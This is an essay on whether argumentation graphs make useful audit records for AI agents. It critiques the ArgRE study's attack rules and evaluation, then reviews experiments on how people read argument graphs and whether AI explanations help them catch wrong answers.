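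The attack from a6 on a2 is doubtful in any case. According to the paper, the language model compares only proposals and refinements, and only across separate negotiations, but a2 is a critique from the same negotiation as a6. In the main experiments, the system kept no attacks from the language model.

The rules seem to require an attack from a5 on a1, but the trail doesn't include one. A refinement attacks an earlier proposal by the same agent if it supersedes that proposal. The Safety agent made both a1 and a5, and a5 supersedes a1. The rule's wording fits a1 better than a3, which is labelled a refinement.

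| Graph | Grounded extension |
|---|---|
| Seven published attacks | a1, a5, a6 |
| Without a6 on a2 | a2, a5, a6 |
| With a5 on a1 added | a5, a6 |
| With a5 on a1 added, without a6 on a2 | a2, a5, a6 |
| With a5 on both a1 and a2 added, with or without a6 on a2 | a5, a6 |

The last repair is the safest because the final design then attacks every earlier version and every critique it resolves, so the outcome no longer depends on the doubtful attack.

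### Three versions of a policy

The same fault can arise whenever a firm revises a policy. Suppose version 1 of a retention policy keeps chat transcripts for five years, version 2 for two years and version 3 for one year. If each version attacks only the one before it, version 3 defeats version 2, so version 1 is accepted again. The graph then accepts both a rule to delete a three-year-old transcript and a rule to keep it. With four versions, the graph would accept versions 4 and 2, so the number of revisions determines which outdated rules return.

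It is often right to reinstate an argument when its attacker has been defeated. For example, a legal hold that has ended no longer counts against deletion. But version 1 ended when version 2 came into force, and replacing version 2 later does not bring version 1 back.

Under Britain's *Interpretation Act 1978*, when a new Act repeals a repealing Act, the original law stays repealed unless the new Act includes words reviving it. The U.S. Code section *Repeal of repealing act* (2024) has the same rule for federal law. A firm that wants version 1 back can likewise reissue its text as version 4.

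The fix is to have each version attack every earlier one. For 20 versions, this means 190 attacks instead of 19, but a program can generate them from the version numbers.

This repair assumes that each version replaces the previous one completely. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) presents a benchmark of legal questions for language models, including cases in which a later act may displace an earlier one fully or only within a limited scope. If version 3 changed the period for transcripts but kept version 2's period for invoices, an attack on the whole of version 2 would remove the invoice rule, which is still in force. In that case, each provision needs its own argument and sequence of versions.

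An alternative to attacks between versions appears in Governatori and Rotolo's *Changing Legal Systems*, which treats a rule as a label whose content depends on the date, with only one content at any given time. In their example, a tax rule sets a top rate of 50% from 1 January, and an amendment on 15 February lowers it to 30%. Someone who files on 20 January faces the 50% rate, and someone who files after the amendment faces 30%. A firm could similarly build each graph only from the provisions in force on the relevant date, which seems simpler and leaves no outdated version to reinstate.

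Governatori and Rotolo also distinguish *abrogation*, which usually ends a rule only for the future, from *annulment*, which cancels its effects retroactively. If someone without authority had issued version 2 and the firm had annulled it, version 1 should arguably take effect again, so reinstatement would give the right answer.

The philosopher John Horty used examples with the same structure to argue against reinstatement. In one, Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in department X have at least half a million. The third statement defeats the second, so the first is reinstated and implies that new employees in department X tend to be millionaires. Prakken replies in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* that the representation is at fault, and that the modeller should add an argument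 that the generalisation about Microsoft employees does not apply to new ones, whatever their department. The added attack from a5 on a1 has a similar effect.

Prakken also gives an example in which reinstatement seems right. John says that the suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, who is more credible than John, says that the suspect did not kill the victim. Al, who is more credible than Bob, says that the suspect did. Once Al's statement overrides Bob's, it seems reasonable to accept John's.

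To decide whether a1 should return, an auditor therefore needs to know whether an arrow means "replaces" or "disputes". ArgRE records this in a label on each attack made by its rules. A program could use these labels to flag every accepted requirement that a later version had replaced, and here it would flag a1.

### How many conflicts the language model finds

ArgRE's language model assigns a confidence score to each possible conflict between separate negotiations, and the system adds an attack only if the score reaches a threshold. At the threshold of 0.85 used in the main experiments, it added none. Cheng and colleagues also tried lower thresholds, with one run per project. In the driving project, the system added 18 attacks at a threshold of 0.50. The rules alone produced an average of 12 attacks per graph in that project, so the lower threshold would more than double the total.

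Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model has a "latent detection capability" and that a higher threshold favours precision. But they do not report checking whether the 18 attacks were real conflicts, so readers cannot tell whether the true number is closer to 0 or 18. They did inspect 20 pairs of arguments from the driving project and found no false attacks among those the rules made. That check would not necessarily reveal missing attacks, such as a5 on a1.

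The method used to obtain a model's judgment also affects the results. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two methods on the same debates. One only prompts a model, and the other also uses the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Prompting alone labelled 32.64% of possible relations as attacks, and 17.75% of those attacks were on arguments by the same author. The other method labelled 45.60% as attacks, of which 7.17% were on arguments by the same author. In a debate, such attacks may be labelling errors, since people seldom argue against themselves. In ArgRE they are normal, because an agent's refinement attacks its own earlier proposal, so an auditor would have to exclude refinements before using self-attacks to look for errors.

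More attacks can also create cycles, and then the result can depend on the choice of semantics. In an extended test, agents from separate negotiations criticised each other's accepted proposals. In the driving project, the fast path conflicted with a limit on power consumption. ArgRE excluded both under the grounded semantics and flagged the gap for a person, but it kept the fast path under the preferred semantics. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to ranking Safety above Efficiency and Efficiency above Green, the agent for energy use. But the published weights are 0.3 for Safety and 0.175 for each of the others, so Efficiency and Green tie. ArgRE adds up the weights of all arguments in an extension, so other arguments may have decided the outcome, but the paper doesn't show which.

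### Traces and compliance

The evaluation covers five software projects, with three runs each. A trace is complete if a reader can follow it from an accepted requirement back to the original proposal through every critique and refinement.

| Project | Attacks per graph | Accepted requirements with a complete trace |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 12.0 | 19.0% |
| RollCall system | 13.3 | 30.2% |
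| Library system | 10.7 | 30.4% |
| Cash machine | 7.0 | 53.0% |
| Bookkeeping | 3.0 | 71.9% |
| Average | 9.2 | 40.9% |

Cheng and colleagues write that each accepted requirement comes with a complete trace, but on average most lack one. Traces are least complete in the projects with the most attacks, where an auditor has the most to check. Even a complete trace may not reveal a fault. The published trace for a5 leads back through both revisions to a1, but it does not show that a1 is also accepted.

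The version fault was probably uncommon in these runs. Only about 9% of attacks, fewer than one per graph, came from a refinement replacing an earlier version, and the fault needs at least two such replacements in a row. Unanswered criticism may have been a more common problem. About 85% of attacks, or roughly eight per graph, came from critiques, while only about 6%, or roughly one for every two graphs, came from refinements that resolved a critique. Many proposals may have been rejected simply because the record contained no reply to a critique.

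This could help explain a drop in *compliance coverage*, the share of applicable regulatory clauses that at least one accepted requirement satisfies, as judged by a language model. Coverage was 98.2% without the argumentation layer and 84.7% with it, but the difference across 15 pairs of runs was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to requirements whose later versions left out clauses that the replaced versions had met. But few requirements were replaced, so unanswered critiques may have contributed more than this explanation suggests.

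Compliance coverage can't detect the version fault, because an extra requirement, even an outdated one, can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

### What the ratings measured

Three raters from outside the project scored how well the material justified each accepted requirement, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared 21 requirements that appeared both with and without the argumentation layer. The average was 4.32 with it and 3.07 without it. (The published averages for the individual projects imply 2.98 for the second figure, which would make the difference slightly larger.)

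The raters saw the graph and the traces when the argumentation layer was used, but only the final list of requirements when it was not. They did not know which method was the proposed one, but they could easily see which output included reasons. The result shows that they found more justification in the output with reasons than in the list alone. It does not show that a graph works better than a paragraph giving the same reasons, or that the reasons were correct.

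Agreement between the raters was also low, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They gave the driving and cash machine projects the same average rating, 4.27, although 19.0% of traces were complete in one and 53.0% in the other. The raters may therefore have responded more to the presence of a trace than to its completeness.

The paired comparison also leaves out rejected requirements. In the driving project, the two methods had five requirements in common, and twelve more appeared only when the argumentation layer was not used. The raters scored how well the list justified those twelve, but not whether ArgRE was right to reject them. The study also didn't test whether readers could find a mistake such as the return of a1.

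The published graph contains six arguments, seven attacks and a fixed rule, so an outsider can recompute the result, trace the return of the 500 ms limit to a missing attack and test a repair. A bare list of requirements would allow none of this. But the graph's formal validity did not prevent the mistake, because the computation correctly applied the rule to the wrong set of attacks. A reader could recognise the mistake only by knowing that the agents had already replaced the 500 ms proposal.

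## Whether people draw the same conclusions as the formal rules

A correct record can still mislead a reader who draws a different conclusion from the one the semantics computes. In the deletion graph, the reply that the records are transcripts (C) removes the retention policy's objection (B) to deletion (A), but a person might not dismiss that objection completely. Several experiments have tested this by giving people short sets of arguments and asking what they believe.

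### How much confidence returns

In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010), Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each person read six sets of three arguments with the same pattern as A, B and C. In one set, the claim is that Mary has a large phone bill because she does not limit her phone use. The objection is that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit it. The reply is that she is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. Participants rated the claim's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true).

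The average rating was 5.9 for the claim alone, 4.0 with the objection, and 5.2 when the reply was added. The reply restored a little under two thirds of the lost confidence. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that seeing one objection, even an answered one, leads people to think of others.

A simpler explanation may be that people still half believed the objection after reading the reply, and so had reason to doubt the claim. In a separate check, 18 other people rated the objection's conclusion, and the reply lowered their average rating only from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 means "as false as true". Their reasoning was closer to gradual semantics such as DF-QuAD than to Dung's semantics.

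Rahwan and colleagues conclude that an artificial agent arguing with people may do better not to reveal an objection, even one it can answer. That is sensible advice for persuasion, but an audit trail needs the objections, even if listing them makes some correct decisions look weaker. A little remaining doubt is useful in an audit anyway, because someone still has to check whether the records really are transcripts.

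### One-way and two-way attacks

The people in Dubai may have interpreted the arguments as a different graph from the one the researchers intended. In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) gave the same arguments to 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers treated the attacks that were meant to be one-way as one-way. Most participants thought the arguments attacked each other.

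If both attacks in the phone bill example are mutual, the grounded extension is empty, and a reader who stays unsure about the bill is reading the graph correctly. Readers could misunderstand B and C in the deletion case in the same way, because the premises of the two arguments contradict each other. If a record gives the arguments only in words, the reader has to guess the direction of the attack.

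### Two replies that contradict each other

The semantics give different results for a pattern called *floating reinstatement*, in which two replies defeat the same objection but also attack each other. In the tie between the privacy and retention policies, for example, preferred semantics accepts H, "the firm owes the customer a reply", but grounded semantics does not.

In a second study with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues found that confidence in the claim recovered about as well with two contradictory replies as with a single reply. This favours the preferred semantics, although the sample is too small to show that the two effects are equal.

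Cramer and Guillaume tested the pattern with arguments whose direction people had found clearer in their pilot studies. They asked 130 students at the University of Luxembourg to judge each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. In one set, a 1972 encyclopedia says that amylase is an enzyme and a 2006 article says it is not. Two studies from 2011 correct the article, but one concludes that amylase is a biologically active enzyme and the other that it is an inactive one. Sixty of the students saw sets with this pattern. The table compares their answers about the claim and the objection, the two arguments on which the semantics differ.

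| Topic | Answers that fit preferred semantics | Answers that fit grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 100% | 0% |
| A calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| News reports | 67.5% | 27.5% |

Some students may have already known that amylase is an enzyme, which makes the result for scientific publications less impressive. Prior beliefs probably also affected the news topic, where the claim was that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Even with a single reply, when all the semantics accept this claim, only 40% of students accepted it and 40% rejected it.

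The remaining 25 students saw three replies that attacked each other in a circle. Grounded and preferred semantics accept none of the arguments here. A less common semantics, *CF2*, does not require accepted arguments to defend themselves. It accepts as many arguments from a circle of attacks as it can without accepting two that conflict, then removes whatever they attack. Here it can accept any one of the three replies, but not two together. Each reply removes the objection, so CF2 always accepts the claim. For the claim and the objection, 56% of answers fitted CF2, 12% fitted the other two semantics and 32% fitted none of the three.

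### What discussion changed

In the Luxembourg experiment, each student answered alone, discussed the arguments in a group of three to five, and then answered alone again. *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) reports both sets of answers. The table shows how many individual answers each semantics predicted in this experiment and in a separate one from *Technical report of “Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks”* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019).

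| Semantics | Luxembourg, before discussion | Luxembourg, after discussion | 2019 experiment, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 44.4% | 49.2% | 75.0% |
| Preferred | 57.8% | 68.0% | 68.4% |
| CF2 | 59.6% | 72.4% | 75.5% |

Discussion brought students' answers closer to all three semantics. Before the discussion, even for a claim with just one objection and one reply, answers did not differ significantly from an even split between accept, reject and undecided. Afterwards, most students accepted the claim. But Guillaume and colleagues warn that some students may simply have adopted the majority view of their group. The researchers had also told students that each set had one correct answer, to discourage guessing.

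The 2019 experiment was harder. Its 61 undergraduates imagined searching an island for treasure while the islanders accused each other of being untrustworthy. The participants could make little use of prior knowledge in this setting. Between them, they judged 60 arguments in 12 graphs, with both the text and a drawing available.

Grounded semantics did much better in this experiment, but mainly because it left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. Someone who ticked "undecided" every time would have matched it on 80% of the arguments, more often than the participants did. Cramer and Guillaume think many people used this shortcut. They set aside 12 participants whose answers were often inconsistent and found that 22 of the other 49 had followed grounded semantics whenever their answers were consistent. CF2 best predicted the answers of the remaining 27, with 79.8% accuracy.

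People therefore do not all follow one semantics, and a firm would be unwise to assume that its staff do. This hardly matters for graphs without cycles, because all three semantics give the same result. For a tie, the record should include an explicit note that the grounded extension leaves H undecided, since many readers would accept H. A firm could instead accept the arguments that appear in every preferred extension, which fits the Luxembourg answers better but is much harder to verify.

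Listing the preferred extensions also risks misleading readers who count them. Toniolo, Norman and Oren found in *Enumerating Preferred Extensions* that people tend to agree with a method that bases a conclusion's believability on how many preferred extensions contain it. That number can depend on how the modeller divides up the options. If "delete" and "keep" attack each other, one of two preferred extensions supports keeping the records. If the modeller splits "keep" into "keep on the server" and "keep in the archive", and all three options attack each other, two of three support keeping them, even though the case for doing so is no stronger.

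### The same logic with a different subject

In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014) tested whether people apply priorities between arguments as a formal system does. They recruited 161 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each of whom read one of eight short texts. In a basic text, two speakers contradict each other and there is a reason to prefer the second. For example, a politician says that a region's citizens will be poorer after independence, and a financial expert presents a document that says they won't. The formal answer is to side with the expert. An extended text adds an argument that helps the first speaker, such as newer research that disputes the document, and the formal answer becomes "undecided".

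| Subject | Basic text: sided with preferred speaker | Extended text: undecided | Extended text: sided with other speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50.0% | 63.2% | 15.8% |
| Politics | 63.2% | 68.4% | 21.1% |
| Buying a car | 68.2% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Romance | 68.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |

The formal answer was the most common for every text except the extended romance text. That text also has a different logical form from the other extended texts, so its subject may not be the only reason for the different result. Each percentage comes from only about 20 people.

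The workers also rated their agreement that the second speaker was more trustworthy. The median was 6.5 out of 7 for the basic car text but 2 for the basic romance text, which has the same logical form. Yet just over two thirds of readers sided with the second speaker in each. Many romance readers must have reached the formal conclusion for other reasons. Similarly, a member of staff could agree that a legal hold prevents deletion without accepting the ranking that the record gives as the reason. Asking only whether they agree with the decision would not reveal this.

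Outside knowledge can be valuable too. In the basic weather text, 45% of readers were undecided, and most of them gave reasons specific to the subject. One wrote, "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." This is a mistake when judged by the formal answer, but in an audit it could be an argument missing from the graph. For example, if a reader says that the register of legal holds is often out of date, that is a good reason to check E, "the firm has released the hold". The record should therefore let readers add such objections.

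### What a drawing of the graph changes

*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) compared how 98 master's students rated arguments with and without a graph. The students attended the University of Belgrade's Faculty for Special Education and Rehabilitation and had no background in computer science or argumentation theory. After a short tutorial, 57 saw the arguments as text with a graph and 41 saw only the text. They rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 4.

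The graph group complied much more often than the text group with *anonymity*, the principle that an argument's ranking depends only on its position in the graph. In one task, two historians contradict each other and both contradict an ordinary person's claim about a painter. In another, two detectives contradict each other and both contradict a son's claim that a murder suspect is innocent. The two graphs have the same structure, so anonymity requires the same ranking in both tasks. Across five such pairs of tasks, compliance ranged from 7% to 49% in the text group and from 49% to 74% in the graph group. The difference was clear in three pairs and borderline in the other two.

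But following the anonymity principle could make someone a worse auditor. As the OpenAI example showed, the same graph can describe both a lawful deletion and an unlawful one. An auditor who followed the principle would treat the two cases alike and miss the error. The experiment does not show whether the drawing distracted readers from the content, but a firm should consider the possibility before it replaces text with diagrams.

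A larger study found that graphs had no benefit for compliance with reinstatement. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, recruited 1,048 people in the UK and US through the research platform Prolific. Each rated three arguments from 1 to 5, with or without a graph. In the neutral version, the claim is "It's not going to rain today", the objection is that there are clouds, and the reply is that this type of cloud does not produce rain. To comply with reinstatement, a participant had to rate the claim above the objection, and the reply at least as high as the claim.

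Only 10.3% to 16.5% of participants in each group drew the same conclusions as the formal rules, and the graph made no significant difference. Participants who saw the neutral text with a graph gave average ratings of 4.12 to the reply, 3.17 to the objection and 2.34 to the claim. They rated the objection above the claim, even though the reply had defeated the objection and the claim still stood.

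Petrović and colleagues point out that the claim has no reason attached, whereas the objection does. In the Dubai experiment, each claim came with a reason. The Prolific participants also had no tutorial and took only 100 seconds on average. A record should therefore include the reason, as in "delete the records, because the privacy policy requires deletion on request", rather than just "delete the records". It can also show the computed status beside each argument so that readers don't have to work it out.

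The second study by Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), again found that a graph improves compliance with some principles, but not with simple reinstatement. A short tutorial improved results on several principles. Participants who weren't given a graph also did better when they drew one themselves. A firm might therefore get more from training its staff, or from having them sketch the graph, than from adding a diagram to each record.

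### Rated and tested comprehension

Studies of explanations often ask people how well they understood, which is easier than testing whether they did. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, did this with eight physicians who treat epilepsy at two German hospitals. The physicians read ten real cases of temporary loss of consciousness and gave their own diagnoses. They then rated three types of written argument for the diagnosis:

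- An *attribution* argument names two features of the case that support the diagnosis.
- A *counterfactual* argument says which features would have led to each alternative diagnosis.
- An *exclusion* argument says which features rule out the alternatives.

The physicians rated each argument from 1 to 5 for comprehensibility, plausibility and completeness. Median comprehensibility was above 3 for all three types of argument and highest for attribution arguments. Completeness was moderate for attribution arguments and rather low for the others. Most physicians would not have used any of the three to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous.

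A reader can rate an argument highly without knowing what influenced the prediction. For the attribution arguments, the researchers started with the two most influential features, then replaced any that medical experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis with a less influential feature from the list. This probably made the arguments more plausible, but it also hid any medically odd feature that had strongly influenced the prediction, which an auditor would want to see.

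A comprehension test needs questions with checkable answers, because people can misjudge their own understanding. A member of compliance staff might strongly agree with the statement "I understand why the agent deleted these records". A tester could then ask what the agent should have done if the hold had still been in force. Someone who answers "delete" has not understood the graph.

The earlier experiments show why the distinction matters. In the second Dubai study, people's ratings of their own understanding did not significantly predict whether they accepted the claim once its objection had been answered. The Luxembourg study tested understanding directly by having students draw the attacks between the arguments. They drew 64% of the expected attacks on their own and 80% after discussion. Even this test did not show that they reasoned from the graph. When Guillaume and colleagues applied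 CF2 to each student's own drawing, it predicted 63.6% of the student's final judgments, compared with 72.4% when they applied it to the graph they had intended.

None of these studies used compliance or audit staff. The participants were students, online workers and people approached in public places, apart from the researchers in the pilot study and the eight physicians. Cerutti and colleagues cite a closer precedent, a 1995 experiment by L. Richard Ye on explanations in expert systems for auditing. A firm could test its own staff with graphs from closed cases. It could tell them that one argument is false, ask what the agent should then have done, and compare their answers with the recomputed result.

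## Whether a graph helps readers catch a wrong decision

Compliance staff can understand a graph and still approve a wrong decision, because approving is quicker than checking. Experiments on AI advice measure this by giving people some wrong answers, with or without an explanation, and counting how many they accept.

### Explanations that people can verify

By 2023 the results of such experiments looked contradictory. Explanations improved people's decisions in a few studies, but in many others they had no effect or led people to accept more wrong answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) accounted for this by proposing that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

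Most explanations in these experiments listed the features that had influenced the AI most. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, such a list shows what the AI considered but not whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld contrast this with an AI that claims a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding the path may take a long time, but anyone can check it by tracing it. They compare the path to a certificate for an NP-complete problem. A dispute tree or an admissible set works the same way.

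Fok and Weld's paper lists 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three the team also did better than either alone when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public.

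They also consider the harder question of which of three maze exits is nearest. They expect that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the reader can't compare it with the paths to the other two. Similarly, when policies conflict, a reader who sees only the argument for deleting the records can't verify that decision. The reader also needs to see how the AI handled the retention policy and the legal hold.

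A dispute tree meets that requirement, although someone still has to check the register to verify E, the claim that the firm has released the hold. Fok and Weld also exclude auditing from their argument. They think explanations of how an AI reasons may help people debug it or predict how it will handle new cases, even if the explanations don't help with an individual decision.

### The cost of checking

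Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that *overreliance*, accepting an AI's wrong answer, is partly a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from being right. In five experiments, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall.

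| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Drawing the AI's path on the maze | lower in hard mazes, no clear difference in easy or medium ones |
| Giving the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it | higher in medium and hard mazes |
| Turning the path blue after it crossed a wall | fell to 0%, among 15 people |
| Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | lower |

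The written directions contained the same information as the drawn path, but people had to trace them through the maze themselves. In an exploratory analysis, people did no better with the written directions than with no explanation.

A statement in an audit record, such as "The firm has released the hold", can also be easy to read but slow to check if the reviewer has to find out which register to search and under what name. A link from E to the dated entry would make checking much faster. Incentives matter too, because rewarding reviewers for the number of files they close discourages them from checking.

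The blue path is harder to imitate because the software needed the locations of the walls to colour it. If a firm's software can detect a false claim, it should stop the agent from acting on that claim, so the errors left for human reviewers are mostly those that no program has flagged.

Faster checking can also mean that people miss more errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging AI answers: the source document, passages retrieved from it, and a language model's explanation. The passages and the explanation both saved time without lowering overall accuracy. But people who had the explanation were worse at detecting the AI's errors, which the paper attributes to the explanation also recommending a verdict. An argument graph recommends a verdict too, so each factual claim in it should come with the passage that supports it.

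### The same reasons as a map and as text

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of an argument graph so far. Their system turns a language model's reasons for an answer into an argument map, with coloured lines showing support and objection. Each node contains a short phrase, and hovering over it shows the full sentence. The comparison group read the same sentences as text with headings and bullet points. This is a fairer test than the ArgRE ratings, where one of the two outputs contained no reasons.

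The 204 participants were crowd workers in the United States. About half solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The others solved visual puzzles, in which they had to find the missing figure in a pattern. Each participant saw only maps or only text.

For each of 15 questions, participants gave an answer, read the AI's reasons and then gave a final answer. On five questions, the reasons supported a wrong answer. *Over-trust* is the share of those five on which participants followed the AI, and *error correction* is the share on which they rejected its answer and chose the right one. *Appropriate trust* is the share of all 15 questions on which they accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. The table shows how much the map changed each measure, in percentage points.

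| Measure | Hard verbal puzzles | All visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −19.9 | no significant difference |
| Error correction | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Appropriate trust | +5.7 (p = 0.064) | −16.5 |

The map clearly helped people resist wrong answers on hard verbal puzzles. This is encouraging for argument graphs, because conflicts between policies are also verbal. Appropriate trust rose much less, and the rise was not statistically significant. This may be because the map also made some readers more suspicious of correct answers. The pattern was clearest in participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking. With the map, they followed fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

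The map made no difference on easy verbal puzzles, but this is weak evidence because each participant saw only one easy question with a wrong AI answer.

The map hurt participants' performance on visual puzzles at both levels of difficulty. Participants had to translate its statements back into shapes and positions, and many asked for highlights on the picture itself. They spent less time on each question with the map (28.2 seconds) than with the text (36.7 seconds). Wang and colleagues suggest that the map made people feel they understood, and that they relied on this feeling instead of checking.

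People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. For verbal puzzles, the map group was less satisfied than the text group and found the task more demanding. For visual puzzles, the map group was more satisfied and found the reasons more helpful. Nobody used both formats, so these ratings are not direct preferences, but a firm that chose a format from satisfaction surveys would have picked the worse one for both types of puzzle.

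Unlike an audit, the puzzles put everything a participant needed on the screen. When Wang and colleagues examined 60 sets of reasons for wrong answers, half contained a faulty inference, 43% contained false evidence and 17% left out a crucial constraint. They chose the wrong answers in the experiment to reflect this mix. But even if the AI's reasons omitted a clue, participants could still read it in the puzzle. A reader of the deletion graph has no list of clues, and nothing on the page would reveal the second hold (argument F).

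### Planted errors in worked solutions

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, where the error was.

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step |
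|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Readers were most accurate with the graph, but not significantly more accurate than with the other two interactive formats. All three also had a summary of the problem and a separate colour for each variable, which plain text lacked. These features may account for most of the improvement.

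Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score. How often students found the wrong step is therefore better evidence of careful checking. One of the nine planted errors was a missing step, which is the error most like an omitted argument. The format made no significant difference for this or any other single type of error, although each student saw only one example of each type.

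More structure does not always help. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting an AI's reasoning, with 50 participants. None of the six formats was a drawn graph, but several structured the text, for example as a plan followed by its execution.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Found the planted error | False alarms on correct reasoning |
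|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so the gap in false alarms between the first and third formats is only three or four people. The differences in finding errors are much larger. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, although they did slightly better with ordinary text and raised fewer false alarms.

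These experiments also contained far more errors than a compliance team would normally see. The AI was wrong on 20% of the mazes, a third of the puzzles in Wang and colleagues' study and 90% of the maths solutions. If an agent makes one wrong deletion in 500, a reviewer may go weeks without finding a mistake and start to read less carefully. Staff doing routine work would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

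### Showing the case against the answer

An argument graph differs from most explanations because it includes objections. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing both sides helps. High-school graduates judged AI answers to maths, physics and chemistry exam questions that most of the participants could not solve with confidence. Half the answers were wrong.

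| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, while the two-sided argument helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Participants called the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time and the two-sided one 72.4% of the time.

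Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to dispute trees. Readers in Palod and colleagues' study could weigh the case against the answer, whereas in a dispute tree the proponent always makes the final argument. A reader who sees B and D raised and then defeated might find the deletion more convincing than if the record had never mentioned them. A record could counter this by showing which reply is easiest to doubt, or what new fact would reverse the decision.

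### What readers add to an explanation

Readers also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for simple models that predict disease risk. One was a bar chart of each biomarker's overall importance to the model. Another was a map of how one person's result would change with two biomarkers, such as glucose and body mass index.

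For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation settled the first statement but not the second. For example, the map could not show whether its two biomarkers were the most influential of the seven, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

Participants answered 85% of the first kind of question correctly with the map and 68% with the bar chart. The other two explanations, a description of the model and a statement of what change would reverse the result, scored 50% and 53%. The best score on the second kind of question was only 39%, for the statement of what would reverse the result, and guessing among three options would give about 33%. The map and the bar chart, which people had understood best, did significantly worse than that. For the bar chart and the description of the model, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more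 confident than those who correctly said they could not draw one.

The test format may explain part of this, since people may be reluctant to tick "cannot infer" when they have just read an explanation. Most participants also knew little about machine learning. Compliance staff may be more careful, but the deletion graph makes the same mistake easy. According to E, the firm has released the hold. A reader can take this to mean that no hold covers the records, which the graph does not show.

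Xuan and colleagues suggest stating the limits of an explanation. For E, the record could include the note "The agent checked hold 1. It did not search for other holds." A reviewer who reads the second sentence knows to look for other holds. The firm's software would have to generate such notes from the log of the agent's searches, because an agent that never considered a second hold would not mention that it hadn't searched for one.

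### Safety cases

Engineers have used a similar kind of record, the *safety case*, for decades. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and the armed forces use them for aircraft. Many engineers draw the argument as a graph, with the main claim at the top, more specific claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

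The best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that careful work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

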